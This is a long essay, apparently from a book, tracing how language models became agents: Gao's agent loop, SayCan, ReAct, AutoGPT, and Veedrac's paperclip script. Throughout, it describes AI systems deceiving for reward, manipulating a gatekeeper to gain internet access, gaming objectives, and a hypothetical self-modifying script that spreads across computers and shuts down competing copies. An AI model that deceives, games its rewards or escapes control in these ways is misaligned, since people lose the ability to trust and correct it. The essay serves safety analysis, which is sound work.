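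They claimed that language agents had received "comparatively little attention", based on a short literature review. Besides the 2016 paper, the review covers a set of test environments in which an agent moves around a grid, and two overviews of safety research that did not focus on language. This is a small sample, and they made an exception for the 2012 oracle paper, which they called foundational for their work. That paper assumed that the system was as intelligent as a human and only answered questions. They dropped both assumptions, so they could discuss GPT-3 as well as systems that did not exist yet.

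"Alignment of Language Agents" (2021) argued for working on language agents first because language models were improving quickly and companies can release software faster than robots. A system limited to text also seemed easier to control. It might be able to explain its behaviour in words, although the paper added that it would need an incentive to give true explanations.

#### Three sources of misspecification

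Kenton and colleagues traced bad behaviour to misspecification, a gap between what the designer intended and what the designer built. They found three places where it can arise.

- **Data.** GPT-3 learned from web pages that contain prejudice and factual errors, and a model that predicts such text well will reproduce both. Kenton and colleagues also expected that later models would learn from text that earlier models had written, and so become more confident in their own output.
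- **The training process.** The data can be fine and the training method still wrong. An oracle that earns its reward by making predictions come true, as in the bank example, is one case. Another involves interruptions. Two standard reinforcement-learning algorithms, Q-learning and SARSA, differ in that only the first learns to ignore the possibility that a person will interrupt it, so a designer who wants that result can pick the wrong one by accident.
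- **New situations.** Designers cannot foresee everything that users will type. One user asked GPT-3 which colourless green ideas sleep furiously, and it answered as if the question made sense. Another user found that examples in the prompt could teach it to handle some nonsense questions properly, but many others still got nonsense answers.

#### Deception, manipulation and gaming

For deception, Kenton and colleagues adapted a definition from research on animal signals. An agent deceives a person if:

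1. the person registers something, Y, from the agent, which can include the agent's silence;
2. the person responds in a way that benefits the agent and would be appropriate if Y meant that X was true;
3. X is false.

The definition does not require the agent to intend anything, which is useful because nobody knows how to establish what a language model intends. A benefit can simply be a higher reward. For example, suppose a chatbot is rewarded whenever a user presses a thumbs-up button. If it tells a student that a weak essay is excellent and the student presses the button, the reply counts as deception. Giving the wrong date for a battle would be an error if the chatbot gained nothing by it. Designers can do more about deception than about errors in general, because they choose what the system is rewarded for.

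The definition fits some language models much better than others. A model trained only to predict text gains nothing from a reader's reaction, since its training score depends on how well it matches existing text. Unless its behaviour suggests another goal, its false statements are errors. A model trained with human feedback, as ChatGPT later was, can gain from pleasing the people who rate it.

Their definition of manipulation also requires a response that benefits the agent. The agent must have caused the response by bypassing the person's rational deliberation, putting the person in a faulty state of mind or applying pressure. Their examples include flattery, guilt and a threat to end the conversation. They admitted that the definition could also cover a joke or a story with a plot twist. They worried most about an agent that manipulates people into giving it better feedback, and one that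 persuades a human gatekeeper to give it internet access or physical equipment.

The paper also covers harmful content, such as discriminatory language and dangerous advice. Doctors who tested GPT-3 as a chatbot for patients reported that it encouraged suicide in reply to a direct question.

Kenton and colleagues expected language agents to game their objectives, scoring well without doing what the designer wanted. This had already happened with a system trained to summarise text using reinforcement learning from human feedback. It eventually produced summaries that the model predicting people's preferences scored highly but actual people rated poorly. In a 2017 experiment, a system learned to negotiate by bargaining with copies of itself, earning a reward only for successful deals. It developed a language that no human could follow, and the researchers found that it had also learned to deceive,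 although nobody had designed it to.

The evidence for these predictions was uneven. Harmful content and gaming had both occurred in real language systems. The evidence for deception came from the negotiation experiment, a narrow game, and manipulation had no experimental evidence. Kenton and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet studied how to measure manipulation by language agents in particular.

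The researchers had no reliable remedy for deception either. One proposal was debate, in which two AI systems argue in front of a human judge, in the hope that lies are easier to refute than to tell. The researchers thought debate was worth trying, but warned that a system rewarded for being convincing may lie when the truth is complicated and a simple lie would be more persuasive.

### Text connected to actuators

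Kenton and colleagues conceded that the line between their two kinds of agent "can be fuzzy", because somebody could connect a language agent's output to motors or other devices that move things. They kept the distinction because they believed that text-only systems had important risks of their own. A year later, Google's kitchen robot, SayCan, came close to being a language agent connected in this way.

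Models that control software are harder to classify than models that control robots. In the library example, the model wrote "Email Dana", and a program sent the email. The model fits the definition of a language agent in the introduction of the DeepMind paper, because it only outputs text and controls no physical actuators. It does not fit a later passage that describes language agents as acting through text communication with a human, because its text went to a program. It is not clearly a delegate agent either, since the same passage describes delegate agents as taking physical actions. Sending an email or opening a web page falls between the two categories.

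One of the paper's examples, a system that plays a text-based game, was close to a language-model agent. The system types a command such as "open door", and the game carries it out and returns a text description of the result. If an engineer replaced the game with an email account, the same agent loop would act on the real world instead of a fictional one. Kenton and colleagues did not discuss that replacement.

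The paper came closest to discussing tools when it suggested that a debating system might need to retrieve information to refute a lie. It treated retrieval as a safety measure and did not consider its risks. It described a language agent gaining wider powers by manipulating a gatekeeper. Nine months later, OpenAI gave GPT-3 access to the web in WebGPT because its engineers wanted better-supported answers, so the model did not have to manipulate anyone. The paper also did not discuss how, when a model runs in a loop, an error in one step can spoil all the later ones and text returned by a tool can change what the model does next.

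The phrase "language agent" later took on almost the opposite meaning. DeepMind used "language" to mark a limit on what the agent could do, but after systems such as ReAct, researchers used the phrase for an agent that reasons and chooses actions in language. Karthik Narasimhan is connected to both uses, since Kenton and colleagues cited his 2015 work on text-based games as an example of a language agent and he later co-wrote ReAct. In the newer sense, a language agent may send emails, run code or control a robot, which would make it a delegate agent in DeepMind's 2021 terminology.

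### Bias, misinformation and unequal benefits

A second group of researchers also thought that text could do serious harm, but their objections began with the training data rather than with oracles or deceptive machines. In the same month as the DeepMind paper, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) asked in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* whether language models could be too big. They argued that ever larger collections of web text overrepresent the views of dominant groups, contain biases that can hurt marginalised people, and become too large for anyone to document properly. They recommended that developers weigh the environmental impact and financial cost first, choose and document their data carefully, and look for research directions other than larger models.

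A model can cause any of these harms without having a goal or being highly intelligent. A recruiter who uses a biased model to summarise applications can treat people unfairly even if the model has no harmful goal. These harms challenge the belief that text is harmless more directly than the oracle argument does, because they can arise from systems that companies already had.

Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, organised such concerns into 21 risks and labelled each one "observed" or "anticipated". The risks fall into six areas:

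- discrimination, exclusion and toxic language;
- leaks of private or sensitive information;
- misinformation, such as bad medical or legal advice;
- malicious uses, such as disinformation, fraud and help with cyberattacks;
- harms from conversation, including misplaced trust and manipulation;
- harms to jobs and the environment, and unequal access to the benefits.

The last area involves power. Weidinger and colleagues pointed out that many people have no access to language models, and that the benefits and risks are spread unevenly across the world. These problems would remain even if every model did exactly what its designers intended.

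The two accounts overlap more than their different vocabularies suggest. Four of the six people who wrote the DeepMind paper on language agents also worked on the list of 21 risks, and both papers discuss prejudice learned from web text, users who trust a human-sounding system too much, and manipulation in conversation. The accounts differ mainly about causes. Kenton and colleagues looked for a designer's mistake, so they set aside malicious use and the unfair distribution of benefits as important matters that others were covering. Bender and colleagues questioned the decision to build such large models.

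Neither of these two programmes examined language-model agents closely. Weidinger and colleagues excluded risks that depended on capabilities several years away, referring readers to the oracle paper and to Kenton and colleagues for some of them. They also excluded risks specific to particular applications, and models that combine language with robotics. These limits were sensible for a report that was already long, but they ruled out models that operate a browser or a robot, which Kenton and colleagues had mentioned only in passing.

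### Persuasion experiments in 2026

By 2026, researchers could test how strongly text alone influences people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system without being told which, and then rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI system about something unrelated to politics.

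The human persuaders were much better prepared than those in most earlier studies, and the best could win £1,000. The table shows how many points more participants' ratings changed, on average, than the comparison group's.

| Human persuaders | Preparation | Change they produced | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | About 3 hours of practice in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
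| 19 professional canvassers | Topics 7 days in advance | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters, including 4 world champions | About 8 hours of paid research on topics they had chosen, plus practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Hackenburg and colleagues then tried to close the gap. They gave 43 of the debaters about eight hours with a coaching tool that showed what the AI would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. The debaters improved by only one point, which could have been chance. Limiting the length and speed of the AI's messages worked much better. Normally it wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held it to roughly human levels, it did no better than the coached debaters.

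The likely explanation is the amount of information. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the slowed version about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in average persuasive effect. This correlation between group averages doesn't prove that the claims caused the persuasion, but the result of slowing the AI down also supports that explanation. Three years earlier, *Artificial Influence* (2023) had suggested other advantages, such as that an AI can draft many replies and pick the most persuasive, has no reputation to protect and doesn't tire, but the AI in these experiments did not need most of them.

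True and false claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and participants whose partners made a larger share of false claims were barely more likely to think they had been lied to (a correlation of 0.05). These results weaken the main reason for thinking that recommendations are safe, because a reader who cannot recognise a false claim cannot correct it. They also give some support to Kenton and colleagues' worry that rewarding a system for being convincing may not reward it for telling the truth.

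In the fourth experiment, the AI competed with 18 canvassers from a company that had raised money for Save the Children. Each participant could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. The average donation was 6.6 pence higher with the canvassers than after an unrelated chat, and 21.3 pence higher with the AI. The AI had no access to the participants' money, so it had to persuade them to donate.

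These experiments measured the ability to persuade, and a donation to charity is hardly a harm. The researchers had also instructed the AI to persuade, so the experiments cannot show that a system would start manipulating people by accident, as Kenton and colleagues feared. They are more relevant to the fraud and disinformation that Weidinger and colleagues listed under malicious uses. Hackenburg and colleagues also raised the possibility that, if both sides in a political contest use the same few systems, the companies that build them could influence the result by deciding which positions their models will argue for.

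The participants were paid volunteers talking by text to strangers, and people may respond differently to a friend, a doctor or a spoken voice. The effects also faded. When the researchers followed up in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In the charity experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later. But many people now talk to chatbots every week, and the experiments did not test whether repeated conversations would make the effect last.

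## Turning a language model into an agent with a loop

In August 2020, about three months after the release of GPT-3, the AI researcher Leo Gao published a plan for turning a language model into an agent. *Building AGI Using Language Models* (Gao, 2020) appeared first on his blog and then on LessWrong in November. The debate about oracles had considered how text could do harm when a person read it and acted on it, but in Gao's design a program acts on the text.

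Gao did not think GPT-3 was dangerous in itself. It had no memory of past interactions and could not pursue goals. He compared it with chess and Go programs, which are impressive in a single field. But he thought language differed crucially from chess because text contains information about the entire world.

### Why predicting text might require a model of the world

Gao argued that a language model in training improves at first mostly by learning grammar and spelling. Once it has learned those, it can improve further only by getting subtler things right, such as logic, human behaviour, and cause and effect. For example, a model that has learned that ice cream melts will better predict the words that follow "She left the ice cream in the sun, and when she came back it". Gao concluded that a very good predictor of text would need a world model, an internal picture of how the world works.

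Language is partly random, so there is a limit to how well any model can predict it. This limit is the Shannon entropy of language, H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), where p(x) is the probability of the text x. It is the average number of bits needed to specify a text. Gao pictured progress towards this limit as a series of stages, each covering half of the remaining distance. A simple program that chains words together covers the first half, followed by grammar, staying on topic and logical consistency, which leaves one sixteenth of the distance. The fractions only illustrate the idea, and Gao did not measure them.

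He also suggested a way to estimate how much a model's predictions still need to improve. People who demonstrated GPT-3 usually generated several texts and published the best. If it takes N attempts to get one good text of L tokens, the model needs to improve by roughly log₂(N)/L bits per token to write that well every time. If one in eight 100-token texts is good, the required improvement is only 0.03 bits per token. By this estimate, a small improvement in prediction could greatly improve the answers.

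Gao said his assumption most likely to be wrong was that larger models would develop better world models. He thought developers would probably get close to the entropy limit, but that nobody knew how close they had to get for the plan to work. Models with one trillion, 10 trillion and 100 trillion parameters would provide the evidence.

### Gao's design, step by step

Gao used the goal of getting as many paperclips as possible, a standard example in AI safety of a harmless goal that a powerful machine might take much too far. The design works as follows:

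1. The program keeps a written summary of the agent's situation.
2. It asks the model to continue a text that describes the situation and introduces a list of things the agent could do. The continuation supplies the possible actions.
3. It asks the model to predict the result of each action. In Gao's example, the agent goes to eBay, sorts paperclips by price and spends $100 on the first item, and the model predicts how many paperclips it will have.
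4. A search algorithm does this for many sequences of actions, averages the predicted rewards and picks the action with the highest average.
5. The model splits the chosen action, such as finding the cheapest way to buy paperclips, into sub-goals, such as checking the prices on Amazon.
6. The model translates the sub-goals into code, commands or key presses, and the computer carries them out.
7. An input module turns the result, such as a screenshot or a web page, into text. The model adds the important parts to the summary and sometimes deletes old information to make room.

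The program then starts again with the new summary. Gao left the details of input and output open because he thought many methods would work.

Gao doubted that the model could consider enough possible outcomes if it were simply asked for the best action, so he added Monte Carlo tree search, which DeepMind had used in AlphaZero. The search simulates n possible futures that begin with action a and estimates the action's value as the average of their rewards, (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ)/n. The program in the library example skips this step and carries out whatever the model proposes first.

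The model needs no goal of its own in this design, because the program supplies one through the questions it sends. The program could also use the same model to look for ways to get rid of paperclips. Whether a language model could become an agent without anyone building such a loop is a separate question.

### Invented example: two ways to buy paperclips

Suppose an agent has $100 to spend on as many paperclips as possible. It can buy them from an unknown seller with very low prices or from a shop it has used before. The search uses the model to predict the result of each purchase three times. All the numbers are invented.

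| Purchase | Simulation 1 | Simulation 2 | Simulation 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap seller | 20,000 | 20,000 | 0 | 13,333 |
| Known shop | 15,000 | 15,000 | 14,000 | 14,667 |

In the third simulation, the cheap seller takes the money and sends nothing. The search therefore picks the shop, even though the cheap seller does better in the other two.

Now suppose the model learned from many cheerful reviews of cheap sellers and few reports of fraud. It predicts 20,000 paperclips in the third simulation as well, which raises the seller's average to 20,000, so the search picks the seller. A smaller error would also reverse the choice, because any prediction above 4,000 there is enough for the seller to win.

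Bad luck can cause the same mistake. If the seller cheats one buyer in three and the model predicts this correctly, three simulations will contain no fraud about 30% of the time, because (2/3)³ is 8/27. With 300 simulations, the search would pick the wrong seller less than 1% of the time. But if the model underestimates the chance of fraud, putting it below about 27%, extra simulations only make the search more likely to pick the cheap seller.

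The search also ignores anything the scoring question leaves out. If the owner needed the $100 for rent, the agent would spend it anyway unless somebody had included the rent in the goal.

### The reception in 2020

Gao described his design as more of a thought experiment than something that would happen soon, because GPT-3 was not good enough at predicting events. Even so, he thought this might be the closest anybody would get to a chance to sound the "fire alarm" for AGI, meaning a signal to everyone at once that AGI is coming. He wrote that there was now "a concrete path to proto-AGI that has a non-negligible chance of working".

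In a footnote, Gao compared a language model used only for prediction with an oracle AI, and said it was unclear whether such a model could predict the effects of its own answers. An oracle would need that ability to cause a bank failure by predicting it. He also suggested that a strong enough agent might not need any means of acting in the world, but hoped that agents based on language models would not become that strong.

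One LessWrong reader responded to the idea with a joke, that theory and practice are the same in theory but not in practice. In 2020, Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, took questions on the Effective Altruism Forum about the long-term case for working on AI and related topics, in *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*. A participant quoted Gao's argument to him as a concrete way in which a later GPT model, with human help, might lead to an early form of AGI. The quotation shows that Gao's post had reached people who worked on AI governance, but not that they agreed with it.

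Others had thought of combining GPT-3 with a system that acts. In a LessWrong thread about the model's release, one commenter thought GPT-3 looked more like a broad service than a step towards general intelligence. He expected it to do what people asked rather than come up with things to do, although he thought applying it recursively might produce some interesting wandering. Another replied that the obvious next step was to plug it into a reinforcement-learning agent. For example, engineers could fine-tune GPT-3 on a guide to the computer game NetHack and pass its internal representation of the text to a game-playing program. In that proposal, the language model supplies knowledge and a separate system learns to act by trial and error. Gao's agent needs no such training, so it is much easier to build, but it depends on what the model already predicts.

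Steven Byrnes, another writer on LessWrong, had more basic doubts about language models. In *Can you get AGI from a Transformer?* (Byrnes, 2020), he asked whether enlarging the kind of neural network behind GPT-3 would be enough for general intelligence, and suggested three reasons why it might not be:

- **New ideas.** He was confident that a model could learn a concept such as quantum capacitance from many examples of people using it. He doubted that it could learn the concept permanently from one good explanation, as a physicist can, or invent it.
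- **Time to think.** GPT-3 passes its input through 96 layers of calculation and then produces a word. A person who is stuck on a problem can keep thinking, but the number of layers is fixed.
- **Unfamiliar situations.** He thought that the network learned to imitate human-like thinking, and that the imitation might break down in cases unlike its training data.

An agent loop helps most with the limited computation a model can do in one call, because a program can call the model hundreds of times and each call can build on text from earlier ones. Byrnes acknowledged that a neural network combined with tree search might succeed where the network alone would fail. The loop helps less with learning new ideas, because adding a note to the agent's summary doesn't change the model's parameters. Byrnes had very low confidence in his argument and almost deleted the post. In 2023 he added a warning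 that readers should not assume he still agreed with it.

The LessWrong post *larger language models may disappoint you*, which was sceptical about the effects of making models bigger, described many people on the site as already seriously worried that the first superhuman AGI would resemble GPT. Its author thought nearly everyone was either too impressed by larger models or not impressed enough.

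### Kokotajlo's scenario for 2026

Daniel Kokotajlo, then at the Center on Long-Term Risk, went further than Gao by giving dates. In *What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021), a fictional history posted in August 2021, he wrote the most realistic account of 2022 that he could, assumed it had happened, and then wrote 2023 in the same way, continuing to 2026. He expected real events to diverge from the story quickly.

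The systems in the story, which Kokotajlo called "bureaucracies", consist of many model calls that work together. For example, when a user types "Buy me a USB stick", one part of the system interprets the request and activates a "smart buyer", itself a small group of model calls. The smart buyer searches the web, perhaps compares prices and reviews, and makes the purchase. Other parts might build a website from the user's files. Kokotajlo pointed out that a working product would produce a lot of data for training better models.

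| Year | Bureaucracies in Kokotajlo's scenario |
|---|---|
| 2022 | The first ones appear but are not very useful |
| 2023 | Excitement and investment are enormous, but most products do not work yet |
| 2024 | Some products start to work. Models write notes to themselves, but easily get distracted and end up writing gibberish |
| 2025 | Developers let models run for longer instead of making them bigger. One system plays Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, as well as human experts |
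| 2026 | AI assistants finally work for serious economic tasks |

The scenario contains no dramatic warning about safety. In 2024, AI systems make obvious mistakes that developers soon correct. For instance, a chatbot whose reward depends on conversation length starts stalling, and its developers change the reward. In 2025, researchers set up situations in which AI systems could gain by betraying people, and some systems press a button to "kill all humans". But other set-ups produce very different behaviour, so people can find evidence for almost any conclusion and nobody is very shocked.

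Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, asked Kokotajlo how his story had held up. Kokotajlo said its "bureaucracies" were basically what people now call agent frameworks, and its "notes to self" were chain of thought. He had worked out both by asking what the obvious next step was once a model could predict text well, but he thought he had been lucky with the exact years. He had been too optimistic about how soon new chip factories would open, and he thought he was probably wrong to expect AI propaganda to divide the internet into separate political territories by 2026.

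Some praise for Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario overstates how good it was. *Introducing AI 2027* (Alexander, 2025) calls it "a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history of the last four years", but Scott Alexander is not an independent judge, because he worked with Kokotajlo on *AI 2027*, a later scenario. He also wrote that the 2021 scenario came out two years before ChatGPT, when only researchers and a few hobbyists had ever talked to an AI. The gap was about 16 months, and the day after posting the scenario, Kokotajlo added a note reporting 10 million active chatbot users in China. The forecast is still impressive because it described how the systems would work and roughly when they would become useful.

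### SayCan: choosing a robot's next step

In 2022, laboratories tested loops of this kind. SayCan, Google's kitchen robot, dealt with the weakness in the paperclip example by not relying on the language model to predict what would work. The robot has a fixed list of skills, such as "find a sponge" and "go to the table". For each skill, the program multiplies two numbers:

score = p(skill is a useful next step | instruction) × p(skill will succeed | current scene)

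The language model supplies the first probability, and a separate network that learned from the robot's successes and failures supplies the second. Suppose a user has spilled a drink and no sponge is in view. The language model might give "pick up the sponge" 0.5 and "find a sponge" 0.4 (these numbers are also invented). If the second network gives them 0.1 and 0.9, their scores are 0.05 and 0.36, and the robot looks for a sponge first. After the robot carries out the skill, the program adds it to the text and scores the skills again, stopping when "done" gets the highest score.

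Ahn and colleagues tested the system on 101 instructions and counted an attempt as successful if at least two of three human raters agreed that it was.

| Test | Correct plan | Task completed |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of an office kitchen, where the robot had learned its skills | 84% | 74% |
| Real office kitchen | 81% | 60% |

When the researchers removed the estimate of what the robot could do, the share of correct plans in the copy kitchen fell from 84% to 67%. When they removed the language model and gave the instruction directly to the robot's control system, it completed none of the tasks. The robot did worst on long tasks, completing 47% of them in each kitchen. The language model often ended these too early, for example after the robot had brought one of two objects. It also did poorly on requests such as one for a snack that is not an apple, although this improved when the researchers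 had it write out an explanation first.

When Ahn and colleagues replaced an older language model, FLAN, with a better one, PaLM, their robot's correct plans rose from 70% to 84% and its completed tasks from 61% to 74%. They described this as halving the errors, which is nearly right for plans, but the share of tasks the robot failed to complete fell by only a third. The robot had become more capable without any change to its body or skills. This result was important for forecasting, and it supported Gao's expectation that progress in language models would carry over to agents built on them.

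SayCan's robot could use only the skills on its list, whatever the model suggested. Gao's agent, which turns text into code, has no such restriction. Ahn and colleagues also noted that SayCan might not get the feedback it needed if a skill failed, and they pointed to a follow-up system, Inner Monologue, that added success reports and scene descriptions to the text.

### ReAct: reasoning between actions

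ReAct put the loop into software and let the model write thoughts between its actions. Yao and colleagues tested it on two interactive tasks. ALFWorld is a text game set in a simulated household, where the player might have to find a piece of paper and examine it under a lamp. A game can take an expert more than 50 steps. WebShop is a simulated online shop with 1.18 million real products, where the agent has to buy one that meets a customer's requirements.

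| System | ALFWorld, games won | WebShop, fully correct purchases |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 71% with the best of six prompts, 57% on average | 40.0% |
| Same model and actions, no written thoughts | 45% with the best of six prompts | 30.1% |
| Systems trained for the task | 37% for the best of eight | 29.1% |
| Human experts | Not reported | 59.6% |

The system trained specifically for ALFWorld had learned from 100,000 expert examples of each type of task, while ReAct needed two examples in its prompt for ALFWorld and one for WebShop. A small team with access to a good enough model could therefore build an agent for a new task in an afternoon.

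ReAct did less well at answering questions using Wikipedia. On one set of questions, it answered 27.4% correctly, compared with 29.4% for a model that wrote out its reasoning without looking anything up. Yao and colleagues examined 200 answers by hand. Invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the failures without Wikipedia and none of ReAct's. But bad reasoning became more common with the loop and accounted for 47% of ReAct's failures, often because the model kept repeating the same thoughts and actions. Another 23% came from searches that returned nothing useful.

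*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) later disputed the explanation for ReAct's success. In its experiments, performance on tasks such as ALFWorld depended on how closely the examples in the prompt resembled the task, not on mixing thoughts with actions or on the content of the thoughts. Even replacing words with synonyms could hurt performance. If this is right, ReAct's scores are weaker evidence of a model's ability to plan in unfamiliar situations than they seemed in 2022.

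In a short ethics statement, Yao and colleagues warned that connecting a language model to the web or to physical environments has "potential dangers", such as looking up private information or taking harmful actions. They had limited these risks by letting the model use only Wikipedia, which it could not edit, and WebShop, where its purchases were not real. They asked other researchers to consider the risks before running larger experiments. They gave practical advice about permissions and did not mention the older fear that an agent might seek power.

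### AutoGPT and the public reaction in 2023

Within six months, anyone with access to OpenAI's models could run such a loop on their own computer. AutoGPT, a free program released in spring 2023, ran on OpenAI's newest model, GPT-4, and needed only a goal from the user. It normally asked for permission before each action, but its "continuous mode" did not. The instructions warned that this mode was potentially dangerous and might take actions the user would not normally approve.

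The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #2* noted that these agents were bad at long-term planning and repeated their mistakes, but still considered them a step towards the dangerous use of autonomous AI because they reduced human oversight. One of the first users gave AutoGPT the goal of destroying humanity and named the result ChaosGPT. It ran a few Google searches, found information about a huge Soviet nuclear bomb and tweeted about it. The newsletter warned that if somebody builds an AI capable of severe harm, only one person needs to ask for that harm. According to one forum commenter, the most common test in AutoGPT's chat channel was to tell it to make paperclips.

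Within weeks, Seth Herd, who writes about alignment, predicted in *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape* (Herd, 2023) that loops would greatly increase the effective intelligence of language models by adding planning, reflection and a memory of earlier steps. He had expected people to try this, but he had not expected it to be so easy. A similar program, BabyAGI, had taken about three days to build, and GPT-4 had written the code. Herd expected the internet to be full of such agents within a year.

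He thought this was terrible news for the pace of AI progress but partly good news for alignment, because people could give an agent its goals in ordinary English and read its reasoning. He did not think this solved the main problems. An agent could misinterpret its goal or lose track of it among sub-goals, and further training could change its behaviour. He warned strongly against a suggestion to give every agent the overall goal of reducing suffering. Since anyone could run an agent, he thought the world would eventually need very strong monitoring, including an end to all encryption. He said he was frightened, short of sleep and unsure of these predictions.

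Some commenters on LessWrong found AutoGPT's failures reassuring. One thought ChaosGPT might be useful, because the model was too weak to do any damage and the public could see how easily somebody might try. Another said GPT-4 could not reliably turn a request into correct commands for other software. A third pointed out that AutoGPT depended on OpenAI's servers, so OpenAI could shut off a misbehaving agent, but that nobody could do this to an agent running on a freely available model. This commenter hoped an early accident would be frightening enough to produce treaties but not large enough to kill everyone.

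Two commenters asked OpenAI's chatbot whether an AI assistant that killed all life on Earth had satisfied a request to end cancer. The chatbot condemned the killing in all eight of its answers, but in several it said that the assistant had technically done what it was told. One commenter worried that an agent's program might check only the first few words of an answer for a "yes", and carry on while its log filled with warnings. The other gave GPT-4 four of the answers to reduce to yes or no, and it returned "no" for all four. They took this as tentative good news, but eight answers to one question are very little evidence.

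AutoGPT's failures were good evidence that it was not dangerous in April 2023, but much weaker evidence about later agents, because anyone could put a better model into the same loop, as Google had done with SayCan.

### Why agents improved more slowly than Herd expected

A later review under the post, apparently by Herd, says that progress had been somewhat slower than he expected, and that he was not sure whether agents had changed the alignment problem yet. He gives two main reasons for the slower progress. Models were worse than he had expected at reasoning step by step, because people seldom write down all their reasoning, so the training text contains little of it. Agents also had trouble reading the code of web pages, though they did better when developers let them look at images of the pages instead. He still expects agents of this kind to be the first dangerous AGIs, and he complains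 that few people were working on the safety problems of agents, as opposed to those of the models inside them.

Kokotajlo's timing was better. He told Collier that 2026 was indeed the year of the AI assistant, but he was judging his own forecast from general impressions.

Kokotajlo wrongly expected developers to get there by training language models on large numbers of games, starting with Diplomacy. Meta's Cicero did play Diplomacy well in 2022, three years earlier than in his story, but the later assistants did not come from that work. By his account, companies instead used reinforcement learning to train models on mathematics, programming and web research problems in specially built environments. Herd's review also credits specialised training for the improvement in reasoning. Gao had mentioned further training only in a footnote, in case prompting was not enough.

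## Whether a text predictor without goals can produce an agent

In Gao's design, a person writes the agent loop and puts the goal into it. In April 2022, the LessWrong user Veedrac asked whether a model that nobody had put in a loop could still produce an agent, though there was a good argument that it could not.

### The argument from absence of goals

The argument starts with training, in which a language model learns to predict existing text. Suppose the text is "She walked to the bank and sat down" and the model predicted "shop" instead of "bank". Training adjusts the parameters slightly to make "bank" more likely, then goes on to the next word of the original text. Because the model's guesses don't change that text, they can't make later words easier to predict, so training never rewards the model for influencing anything.

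Reinforcement learning is different because the system's actions affect what happens next. Training increases the expected reward for a history of events that includes the system's own actions, so the system can get more reward by changing its surroundings.

A language model also keeps no memory between calls, so it cannot carry a plan from one conversation to another unless somebody gives it the earlier text. According to this argument, a predictor is not an agent and has no reason to acquire money or resist being switched off, because it has no goals or lasting memory and has never been rewarded for affecting the world.

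Veedrac's essay, *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* (2022), begins by making this argument as strong as possible. It imagines a model with better intuition than any human who has ever lived, but each call allows only about ten seconds' worth of human thought. Nothing the model discovers in one call carries over to the next. Nothing makes it favour acting in the real world over acting in a story. It has no information about the date or its user, and would get the details of any disastrous plan wrong. Its abilities come from many specialised tricks, with no general method of reasoning that could run for as long as necessary.

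Veedrac also considered whether the model might secretly plan across several calls. Almost nothing in its training would have rewarded that skill, and it would also have had to learn to hide it from its testers. This version of the argument is more convincing than a claim that language models are stupid, because it explains why even a highly intelligent model would have no goals of its own.

### The paperclip script

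In the story, the model's developer needs a lot of paperclips by the next day and asks the model how to get them. It suggests buying them online. The developer asks for a better way, and the model replies with a short program.

The program prompts the model for a list of ideas for getting paperclips. For each idea, it prompts the model for code to carry it out, then runs the code. Every prompt includes a note that the text is part of a script to get the most paperclips by tomorrow, with instructions for calling the model again.

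The developer reads the program, understands it and decides not to run it. Veedrac describes what might have happened if the developer had run it. The program might have crashed, or it might have placed a dozen orders and sent thousands of emails. In the worst case, one call returns a suggestion to measure the remaining time and include it in later calls. The code for this has to rebuild the original program, and the new version leads to further changes. Copies spread to other computers in the developer's cluster. One group of programs starts to record its results in a database, works better than the others and shuts them down. Eventually the system is capable enough to kill everyone, although the model inside it is no more intelligent than before.

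Veedrac's reply to the reassuring argument has four steps:

1. Training a model to do well on many kinds of text gives it some general ability to find answers that work.
2. For many goals, a program that pursues the goal is one of the most effective answers.
3. The model has learned about programs and language models from its training text, so it can produce this answer without having a goal.
4. If somebody runs the program, there is now an agent, and its goal comes from the question.

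Veedrac uses "optimality" to mean how close something comes to the best possible answer. In the title, optimality is the tiger because it is the source of the danger, and agents are the teeth because they are an effective way to get things done. The table shows how the story deals with the reassuring premises.

| Premise about the model | What happens in the story |
|---|---|
| It wants nothing | The user's question supplies a goal, and the script repeats it in each request |
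| It keeps no memory between calls | Programs store results in a database |
| It can think only briefly | Programs call it many times |
| It knows nothing about its situation | Programs inspect the computer and add what they find to later prompts |
| Its work is unreliable | Many versions run at once, and only one has to survive |

All five premises can therefore be true of the model but false of the system around it. Veedrac also thought that forbidding the model to call itself would not help much, since it could suggest using another model. If the developer asked only for advice about a paperclip factory, a good enough model might invent self-replicating machines that somebody could later turn into a weapon. Unlike the script, these examples support the broader claim that very effective answers to ordinary questions can be dangerous even when no agent is involved.

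### Would the script have worked?

Somebody has to run the script, and Veedrac accepted that this makes the model safer than an agent that wanted the developer to run it, because such an agent would try to persuade the developer. In the comments on *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, one reader joked that bored programmers were already connecting GPT-3 to their command lines, and added more seriously that "someone is going to run that code". Veedrac replied that GPT-3's code posed no existential risk, and that code was only a quick and precise example of the many ways text can affect the world.

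The reader was right about what people would do, as AutoGPT's continuous mode showed a year later. *AI Agents That Matter* (2025), a paper about how to evaluate agents, mentions command-line use as an ordinary ability. It also reports that the developers of SWE-agent, a programming agent, limited spending to $4 per run.

The code also has to work. The script calls the model with a command that the model made up, because it had no information about how the developer's computer was set up. As posted, the script misspells a variable name, presumably by accident, so the model would never receive the ideas, only a series of requests to write code for a blank suggestion.

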